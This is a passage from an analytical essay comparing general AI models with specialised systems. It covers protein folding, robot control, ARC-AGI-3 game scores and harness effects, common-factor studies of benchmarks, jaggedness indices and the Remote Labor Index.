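Here $x_j$ is the true position of atom $j$, $T_i$ is the true position and orientation of amino acid $i$, and the hats mark predictions. $T_i^{-1}x_j$ is the position of atom $j$ relative to the position and orientation of amino acid $i$. Distances are in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. An atom 3 ångströms out of place relative to some amino acid counts as 0.3 in the average, and one 10 or more out counts as 1. Rotating the whole predicted protein leaves the loss unchanged, as it should, because a protein's overall orientation is arbitrary.

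The loss for predicting text has neither property. Suppose a coordinate should be 10.0. The text loss depends only on how much probability the model gave to "10.0", so it is the same whether the rest of the probability went to 9.9 or to 3.7. A protein of 300 amino acids has about 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and so more than 7,000 coordinates. A general model could learn to write them all out, but its usual training would teach it very little about which errors matter.

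Later systems replaced some of this special design with general learning methods. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped most of the built-in geometry and learned from randomly rotated examples instead. Meta's ESMFold replaced the search for related proteins with a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids, with some loss of accuracy. But these systems still depend on protein data, and they can't translate a sentence or write a program.

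No published test seems to show a general language model matching AlphaFold without running AlphaFold or a similar program. Protein structure is therefore the clearest exception to the breadth claim among these cases. People can't do this task unaided either, so a theorist who predicted a machine with human breadth need not have expected a general model to do it. The gap is harder to reconcile with the expectation that a superintelligence would do everything better than any existing tool.

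### From Gato to general models that control robots

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt to handle text, games and robots with one network. DeepMind turned words, patches of images, button presses and joint movements into tokens, then trained a transformer with 1.2 billion weights to predict what came next. Most of the training data were recordings of specialised agents doing their own tasks. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks, and matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari video games. With a real robot arm, it stacked blocks about as well as a specialised system. Its replies in conversation were shallow and often false.

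Gato could do many kinds of task, but it learned most of them by imitating specialised agents that engineers had already trained. Pretraining helped it learn some new control tasks from a few demonstrations, but on the Atari game *Boxing* a network trained from scratch did better. This fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's.

Most dedicated robot models still learn from demonstrations. A person operates the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings, as a robot tester explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. General language models can now control robots without such demonstrations, usually by writing code. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and the model painted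 a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a more systematic test. Language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new scenes, where the room, the lighting and details of the task had changed.

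GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts at ten robot tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor and walking to a goal. Every other model also completed the walking task every time. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts. Across all the models, the robots put five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

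A person would find the laundry easier than the piano, but a model can work out in advance which piano keys to press and in what order, while cloth changes shape as the robot pulls it. The difference between planning and handling also shows up on RoboColiseum, a simulated test described in the Chinese outlet 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four leading general models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated model called Paimon at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. With a prompt to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

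Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones, but progress has been fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on two-armed robots, giving them 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. These results suggest that soft objects are not a permanent barrier.

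General models are ahead of specialised ones by some measures. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index, and language models hold the top two places. But these models are still slow and expensive. In a test with real robots, the best one fully completed a tenth of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in tokens.

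Playground also has the best evidence about where the skill comes from. Across 21 language models, those that were better at programming were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Since none of these models was built mainly for robots, the skill appears to have transferred from more general abilities. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its programming scores predict, on an index where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by ten. Playground suggests that developers may have started training their models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm it. If so, the models' initial skill with robots came from general ability, and specialised training is now adding much of the further improvement, as it did in programming and mathematics.

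Results also depend on how the model is connected to the robot, and ready-made components can help a weak model but hinder a stronger one. In tests that predated GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a later test by the data company Toloka, in which Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it chose movements from camera images, against 30% for conventional control software. When Astra could only pick from a menu of ready-made motions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test.

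Google DeepMind combines the two approaches by retraining its general model Gemini for robots. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes Gemini Robotics 2 as part of an industry-wide effort to make one model that works in any robot body. Google is working on it with robot makers including Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, and with more than 100 trusted testers. But Google DeepMind calls the model a milestone rather than the end of the work. The Next Web judged that machines are still far from tidying a room as easily as a person does.

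### When a general model uses a specialised program

A general model with access to a computer can download Stockfish and play at its level, or run AlphaFold on a protein. If using these tools counts as generality, most of the gaps in depth between general models and specialised systems would disappear, which would affect the verdict on the breadth claim.

One argument for counting the use of specialised tools towards a model's generality is that people rely on such tools too. A biologist can't work out a protein's shape just by thinking about it, and grandmasters prepare for tournaments with chess engines. We don't call these people narrow, because part of being intelligent is finding the right tool, using it properly and noticing when its answer is wrong. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that agents may soon be able to use any physical robot as they now use digital tools.

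Taken literally, though, the argument also applies to a menu with one button for Stockfish and another for AlphaFold. The menu would "play" superb chess and "predict" protein structures, but nobody would call it intelligent. The model should be credited with what it adds, such as deciding which protein is worth examining and what the result means for an experiment, but AlphaFold's accuracy still comes from DeepMind's engineers and decades of laboratory work.

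This division of labour resembles Drexler's separate services and Hanson's many tools. Protein structure fits their predictions well, but robotics fits them less well than it did a year ago, because language models now outperform some of the dedicated systems they would otherwise have used.

People also invent tools, and a model that writes the program it needs has a much better claim to generality than one that only runs somebody else's, because it can extend its own range without waiting for an engineer. Some of the credit still belongs to the material it learned from. A model that writes a chess program can draw on decades of published work on alpha-beta search, so its success may be due more to that work than to its own inventiveness.

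Researchers could use chess to measure the difference by giving a model an offline computer with no chess engine or collection of games, and seeing how strong a program it could write and train in a week. They could then repeat the test with a newly invented board game that has no published strategy. A model that built a strong player for both would show that it can create specialised skill where none existed, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by learning many different jobs. The humanoid test already tests this a little, since the models wrote their own code and notes during practice. Within five attempts, Astra mastered the abacus, but no model learned to load the laundry.

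## Unfamiliar games: the ARC-AGI-3 test

Models learn from a huge amount of writing about translation, programming, medicine, poetry and chess. Their skill in those domains is therefore little evidence for or against the new-task claim, the prediction that a general system will learn domains its makers did not prepare it for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games released in March 2026, is meant to test models on something nobody has written about. The leading models scored below 1% at first, but by September one had scored 99.9%.

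### Having skills and acquiring them

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the test, defines intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one has practised for ten years and the other learned it this afternoon. By Chollet's definition, the second person is more intelligent, at least at card games.

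Chollet released the first ARC puzzles with that paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Models grew enormously over the following years but hardly improved at these puzzles, according to The Decoder. GPT-4.5 solved about 10%, while people consistently solved more than 95%. Chollet argued that the field had confused memorised skills with general intelligence.

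Later, models that write out their reasoning did much better. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, suspected that practice on similar puzzles was part of the reason. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper introducing the games, cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 as evidence. Testers gave the model a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which colours the numbers stood for. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the colour code in ARC puzzles. Developers can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. After training on millions of these, a model may not need to learn much to solve a new puzzle.

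The paper argued that models could automate a domain only if their training covered it well and a computer could check the answers exactly. This is close to Hanson's view that a mind gets its power from what it contains, and the first scores on the new games seemed to support it.

### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the available actions include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, nobody tells the player what the shapes represent, what the actions do or how to complete a level. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

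The designers left words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", out of the games. The games rely on basic ideas people learn early in life, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals. To keep the games distinct, the designers looked for single programs that could solve two of them. They considered two games too similar if such a program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

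In tu93, one of the public games, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols, though a newcomer has to discover even this much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a set-up that let the model run code:

1. Astra began with movement and wrote a program to find routes through the maze.
2. It added a second program containing the rules for combat.
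3. It wrote a third to model how the patrols move.
4. It used another program to compare its predictions with what actually appeared on the screen.

The designers intended people to learn in roughly this way, since later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Random play sometimes wins the first level of each game, but the designers checked that a million random actions would not win any later level.

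ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many levels a player finishes and how many actions each one takes. For a single level it is

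$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model used and $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished that level. A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero. The score for a game with $n$ levels is a weighted average in which later levels count for more:

$$E = \frac{1\cdot S_1 + 2\cdot S_2 + \dots + n\cdot S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}$$

Suppose a game has five levels and the human baseline is 20 actions for each. A model finishes the first level in 20 actions and the next two in 40 each, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Each level is weighted by its number, so the model scores 2.25/15, or 15%. Another model that finishes all five levels but takes twice the baseline number of actions on each scores 25%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which ARC Prize caps so that it can't make up for unfinished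 levels.

A model that scores 60% may therefore have finished far more than 60% of the levels. Most people would not score 100%. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The scores in 2026

The table shows results on 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize has to send the games to the companies' servers during testing, so there is a small risk of leaks. The standard set-up is the same for every model, while the adapter uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model. The scores for March come from the paper, and the one for May comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) gives the score for Claude Opus 5, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives those for December.

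| Reported | Model | Standard set-up (%) | With adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
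| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The March scores are close to zero. If every game had five levels, a model could get 0.5% by finishing the easy first level of four games as efficiently as a person and failing every other level. A small specialised network had scored higher, at 12.58%, in a 2025 preview contest, although on different games. It learned to predict which actions would change the screen and used those predictions to guide its exploration.

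By September, however, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting. On average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected models to keep using more actions than people, because it thought they would need to explore much more even in games they could solve. Instead, it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

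Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, but the test doesn't count the reasoning a model does between actions. A model can reason for any length of time, which is expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### What the set-up changes

OpenAI looked into the low scores in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the standard set-up. The set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is at most about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each.

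OpenAI changed both settings. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from one action to the next and summarised the history when it got too long. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, at six reasoning settings. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. That setting presumably left little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from summarising old moves instead of dropping them.

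Since the model's weights were the same in both set-ups, the gap reflects what Astra could remember and doesn't measure whether it could work out the rules. A person who forgot most of their thoughts after every move would struggle too. The standard set-up is still a useful test of whether a model knows what to write down. Astra's notes were good. In one game it recorded `14+=(59,11)`, meaning that clicking the cell at (59,11) lengthens the part with colour number 14. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to manage with such notes alone.

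The higher score is better evidence for the new-task claim because the adapter contains no advice about games and OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the standard score was also a reason for caution when OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the 99.9%.

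Some other set-ups give the model much more help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, without any change to its weights. But people had supplied the strategy, and the researchers reran the games with low scores and kept the better result. Such help also doesn't always carry over to new games. In ARC Prize's tests, a set-up that researchers developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one unfamiliar game and left it at 0% on another.

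### Better learning or more practice

Memory can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard set-up, less than two months apart. Either Astra was much better at learning in general, or OpenAI had trained it on games like these.

Chollet had expected developers to train for the test. In an interview with Fast Company, quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he called their approach to the previous ARC test "preemptive brute forcing", or trying to guess every possible task in advance. He thought the same would happen with ARC-AGI-3, at greater expense.

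Astra's results on other tests give this suspicion some support. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose only from 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 166 for Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on its general index. We might expect a model that had become a far better learner to improve more widely. But most benchmarks measure skills a model already has, so they could easily miss an improvement in learning. ARC-AGI-3 scores can also jump. If a model either understands a game or gets nowhere, and the late levels count most, a modest improvement could turn many failures into near-perfect scores.

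Preparation works for weaker models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built around an open Qwen model and running on a single graphics card without Internet access. It tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, more than GPT-6 Astra scored in the standard set-up, though the two scores come from different sets of games. Frieder attributes this score to many separate design and training choices, including reinforcement learning.

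Even so, practice on similar games could not have taught Astra the rules of the private ones, because ARC Prize designed those to share few mechanics with the public set. Astra still had to discover each game's rules by playing. Practice may have taught it how to explore an unfamiliar game. In the regression experiment by Raventós and colleagues, a network trained on enough different tasks learned a procedure that also worked on new ones. A model that practised on thousands of varied games might likewise become able to learn new games.

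The two explanations are compatible, but how well the result supports the new-task claim depends on whether OpenAI trained Astra on such games. If it did not, the result is strong support, because Astra learned a kind of task its makers had not prepared it for. If it did, only the individual games were new to Astra, and the result is much weaker evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar job. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to know whether it did.

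After the result, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for general AI, according to Pixel Magazine. ARC Prize's report, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is a general intelligence. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is true of few jobs.

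Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Its first-day scores will be especially useful because developers will have had little chance to train for it. They will be easier to interpret than the March 2026 scores if ARC Prize lets the models keep their reasoning from the start.

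## What the cases share and where they differ

General models have overtaken the best specialised systems in some domains and remain far behind in others. The table compares the cases. Its last column matters because developers can train a model on its attempts at huge numbers of problems only where answers are easy to check.

| Case | General model ahead of specialised ones? | How deep? | Cheap to check? |
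|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes | Often as good as human translators, worse in small languages | No |
| Programming contests | Yes | Above 99.8% of Codeforces competitors | Yes |
| Mathematics | Yes | Solves open research problems | Yes, for numbers and formal proofs |
| Written medical advice | Usually | At least as good as a typical physician | Only exam questions |
| Medical scans | Rarely | Below radiologists on hard cases | No |
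| Literary prose | Not in trained writers' judgement | Pleases general readers more than experts | No |
| Chess | No | Strong club player | Yes |
| Protein structure | No | No published result close to AlphaFold's | No, it takes laboratory work |
| Robots | On some tests | Plays a toy piano, can't load laundry | In simulation |
| Unfamiliar games | Yes | Needs fewer actions than the human baseline | Yes |

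General models tend to be strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and the unfamiliar games. But this doesn't fully explain where they do well. A computer can easily check who won a game of chess, yet general models still lose badly to Stockfish. They also came out ahead in translation, which is hard to check automatically.

Both exceptions make sense if a model can become skilled in two ways. It can learn from large amounts of human writing, which works for translation and written medicine, or its developers can train it on tasks where its answers are checked, which they probably have little reason to do for chess. Medical scans and laundry have little of either kind of training material. This explanation fits the table, but it is easy to find one that fits ten hand-picked cases, and companies rarely disclose how much practice their models get in each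 domain.

Researchers have better data on the related question of whether a model that beats others at one task usually beats them at the rest.

### The common factor

Psychologists have asked the same thing about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability lies behind many different mental tests. The simplest version of this idea is the one-factor model:

$$s_{ij} = a_i\, g_j + e_{ij}$$

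Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of AI model $j$ on test $i$, and $g_j$ is how much of the common factor that model has. The loading $a_i$ measures how strongly scores on the test depend on the factor. The remainder $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, such as luck or special practice for that test. Statisticians rescale the scores on each test, and the factor, to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

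Suppose a programming test and a law test both have loadings of 0.8. A model that is two standard deviations above average on the common factor should then score about 1.6 on each, give or take the remainder. The correlation between the two tests is the average product of their rescaled scores:

$$\operatorname{E}\big[(0.8g+e_1)(0.8g+e_2)\big] = 0.8 \times 0.8 \times \operatorname{E}[g^2] = 0.64$$

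The terms containing $e_1$ and $e_2$ average to zero because the one-factor model assumes the remainders are unrelated to each other and to the factor. Rescaling makes $\operatorname{E}[g^2]$ equal to 1. Squaring a single loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which is also 64% here.

In practice, researchers work backwards from the correlations between many tests to find loadings that would produce them. If one loading per test reproduces the correlations well, a single factor is enough. If the programming tests correlate with one another much more than that factor predicts, a separate programming factor is needed.

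*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied this method to 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks, taken from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks covered science, mathematics, programming, long documents, following instructions and using tools. One factor was enough, and it accounted for 75% of the variation. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had a loading of 0.93, which implies a correlation of about 0.87 between its scores and those on GPQA Diamond.

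Earlier studies mostly found something similar. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews three of them:

- Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors correlated with one another, and the statistical fit was poor, probably because the sample was so small.
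- Ilić and Gignac cut a list of 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates. They tried to sort the tests into abilities that psychologists recognise in people, such as fluid reasoning, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A general factor that influenced every test accounted for 66% of the variation.
- Ruan and colleagues used a related method on 77 models and seven benchmarks. One dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation.

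For ranking language models on written tests, a single "smarts" parameter of the kind Hanson questioned does the job fairly well.

### Objections to the common factor

The result depends on which tests researchers include. All ten benchmarks in the 2026 analysis use text, and several reward the same kind of careful step-by-step reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models visual puzzles that involve choosing the figure that completes a pattern. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the low figure suggests that a more varied set of tests could produce a weaker factor.

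According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis now lists almost all of those ten benchmarks as legacy tests, and its main index includes simulated office work. The 75% figure therefore describes an earlier generation of tests. But some evidence, such as the link between programming and robot control in Playground's index, suggests that the factor reaches beyond text.

Errors in the tests are a smaller worry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 2% of the questions in one mathematics benchmark invalid, and 42% in another. Invalid questions mostly add noise, which would make a common factor look weaker than it is. They could make it look stronger only if some models had learned the same wrong answers from leaked copies of several tests.

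A more serious objection is that the common factor might just be model size. Large networks tend to beat small ones at nearly everything, so size alone could make all the tests correlate. Kearns examined this with 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks, including spotting sarcasm, working out dates and tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each model's scores predicted by its number of weights, so size explained some of the correlation but most of it remained.

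Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In the standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors jointly explained. Kearns's own method adds size to the calculation and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. This replaced the dominant factor with three, whose shares were 41%, 36% and 14%. But using the S-shaped curve without size gave almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve assumption therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference.

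Even if size explained the whole factor, the ability would still be general, because enlarging a network would improve its grasp of sarcasm, dates and swapped objects all at once, which doesn't happen when engineers enlarge a chess program. Size matters more to the dispute about where breadth comes from, because a factor that tracks size suggests that breadth owes more to computing power than to clever design.

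### A common factor with large gaps

A strong common factor doesn't mean that each model is about equally good at everything. These three models are invented:

| Model | Programming | Folding laundry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 5 |
| B | 85 | 15 |
| C | 95 | 25 |

The correlation between the tests is exactly 1, since a model that beats another at programming always beats it at folding laundry by the same margin. Yet every model scores 70 points lower at laundry than at programming. The gap doesn't affect the correlation because the calculation first subtracts each test's average. After rescaling, A is one standard deviation below average on both tests, B is average and C is one above, so the rescaled scores don't show that all three are bad at laundry.

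A buyer can therefore use the common factor to judge which model is likely to be better at a new task, but not whether any of them is good enough. People can cite the factor as proof that AI is general, or the laundry example as proof that it isn't, and have their facts right either way.

The 70 points are also hard to interpret on their own. Perhaps the laundry test was harder, and people would score 20 on it. Researchers need a baseline to measure unevenness, and most use human scores.

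### Measuring unevenness against people

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a formula for this comparison. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first express each of a model's scores relative to human scores on the same task:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the human average and $\sigma_i$ is the human standard deviation. They treat any result above 3 as 3 and any below −3 as −3, so that one extreme score can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the results across $N$ tasks:

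$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i - \bar z\right)^2}$$

An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people at everything. Calculating the index for the three invented models would require human scores.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tasks. On the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved an average of 13.2 out of 15 problems. Human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model scored $(13.2-6.24)/3.5 = 1.99$ standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, the original set of coloured-grid puzzles, the model scored 41% and people averaged 64.2%.

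| Model | Mathematics | Grid puzzles | Average | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model was better at both tasks, and it was less jagged because it improved more at the weaker one. The researchers make clear that, with only two tasks, this illustrates the arithmetic and is not a finding about Gemini.

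The example also shows how much the index depends on which people the models are compared with. AIME contestants are unusually good at mathematics. If the models had been compared with ordinary adults, both would have reached the limit of 3 in mathematics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would have been about 2.0 instead of 1.5.

The index counts any result more than 3 standard deviations above people as 3, so a model that is 4 above them at one task and 40 above them at another is rated perfectly smooth. That is reasonable if the worry is about machines failing at things people find easy. But it means the index will tend to fall as models improve, even if the gap between their strengths and weaknesses keeps growing.

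A cleaner way to find unevenness is to keep the task the same and change only how the model receives it. Haznitrama and colleagues did this with a memory test in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening them needlessly. The score rises with tokens found and falls with mistakes, and a perfect score is 1. The models could see a full record of their earlier moves.

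On the harder version, with twelve boxes, GPT-5 scored 1.00 with results given as text and 0.63 with results given as pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.87 to almost zero. The puzzle was the same in both formats, so its difficulty doesn't explain the gap. For eleven human players, the difference between text and pictures was not statistically significant. They mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, which the models didn't have to do. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may process images better.

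### Profiles of what models can do

An overall score helps little in predicting which tasks a model will fail. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares having such a score to knowing that a high jumper clears 85% of attempts. Knowing that the athlete can clear two metres is much more useful, because it predicts what will happen at any height.

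The researchers chose 18 capabilities in four groups: memory, control of attention and goals, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. They described six levels of difficulty for each, from 0, where a task doesn't need the capability, to 5, which only a small minority of people could manage. A language model then labelled existing test questions with the level of each capability they required. The researchers used six AI systems' answers to estimate the level at which each system starts to fail.

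The systems differed more between capabilities than between model families, so different companies' models tend to be good and bad at the same things. The invented models A, B and C also have this pattern, which would be expected if a strong common factor exists alongside large gaps. The pattern also suggests a shared cause, such as similar training text and methods, rather than the choices of any one company.

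Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees in six kinds of work how much each capability mattered for their tasks. The answers converged on a core of capabilities, so a weakness in that core would hold a model back in many jobs. The profiles are limited, though, because the researchers had to build them from existing benchmarks, which contain little of the disorder of a real workplace.

### A score for general intelligence

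After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the head of Nvidia and OpenAI's president said that artificial general intelligence had arrived or that its era had begun. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither statement included a definition or a test.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its test has ten parts, based on a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, and each part contributes up to 10% of the total. Many questions adapt tests that psychologists developed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Those were still the latest scores on the project's website in August 2026, so they don't cover the models that have since mastered ARC-AGI-3.

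Each part can contribute at most 10% of the score, so a model can't make up for a bad memory by being superhuman at mathematics. This makes the score a better measure of breadth than most averages, but a total of 90% could still mean a small shortfall everywhere or a complete failure in one part. Hendrycks and colleagues found the most serious weakness in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has learned. A model with full marks in the other nine parts and none in this one would score 90%, but it would have to be taught its job again every day.

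### Whole projects

Whole projects expose weak spots, as PhysicianBench does, because one bad part can spoil the result. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

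Such a fast rise could occur if an agent was already competent at most parts of a project but still failed nearly every project, and its weak spots were then fixed. Real projects are less regular, but suppose that each has ten parts and that a client accepts the work only if all ten are good. An agent that gets each part right 69% of the time, independently of the others, completes about 2.5% of projects. One that gets each part right 91.5% of the time completes 41%.

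The index also shows how uneven a single model can be. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office processes. 吴 suggests that the model does best when the rules are clear and the answer can be checked, and still often fails when a process is long and its goal is vague. The two scores alone can't prove this, because office workers might also find AutomationBench hard. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence, because a professional had completed every project in it. Astra matched the freelancers on only about a fifth of their projects, even though hardly any freelancer could solve the mathematics problems.

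### Gans's model of gaps

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans offers a mathematical explanation of unevenness. He arranges all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number that drifts up and down at random along the line. The AI knows the correct answer at certain points and guesses the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known point to the next.

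If a task lies in a gap of length $X$, at a distance $d$ from the gap's left end, the expected squared error of the guess is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d\,(X-d)}{X}$$

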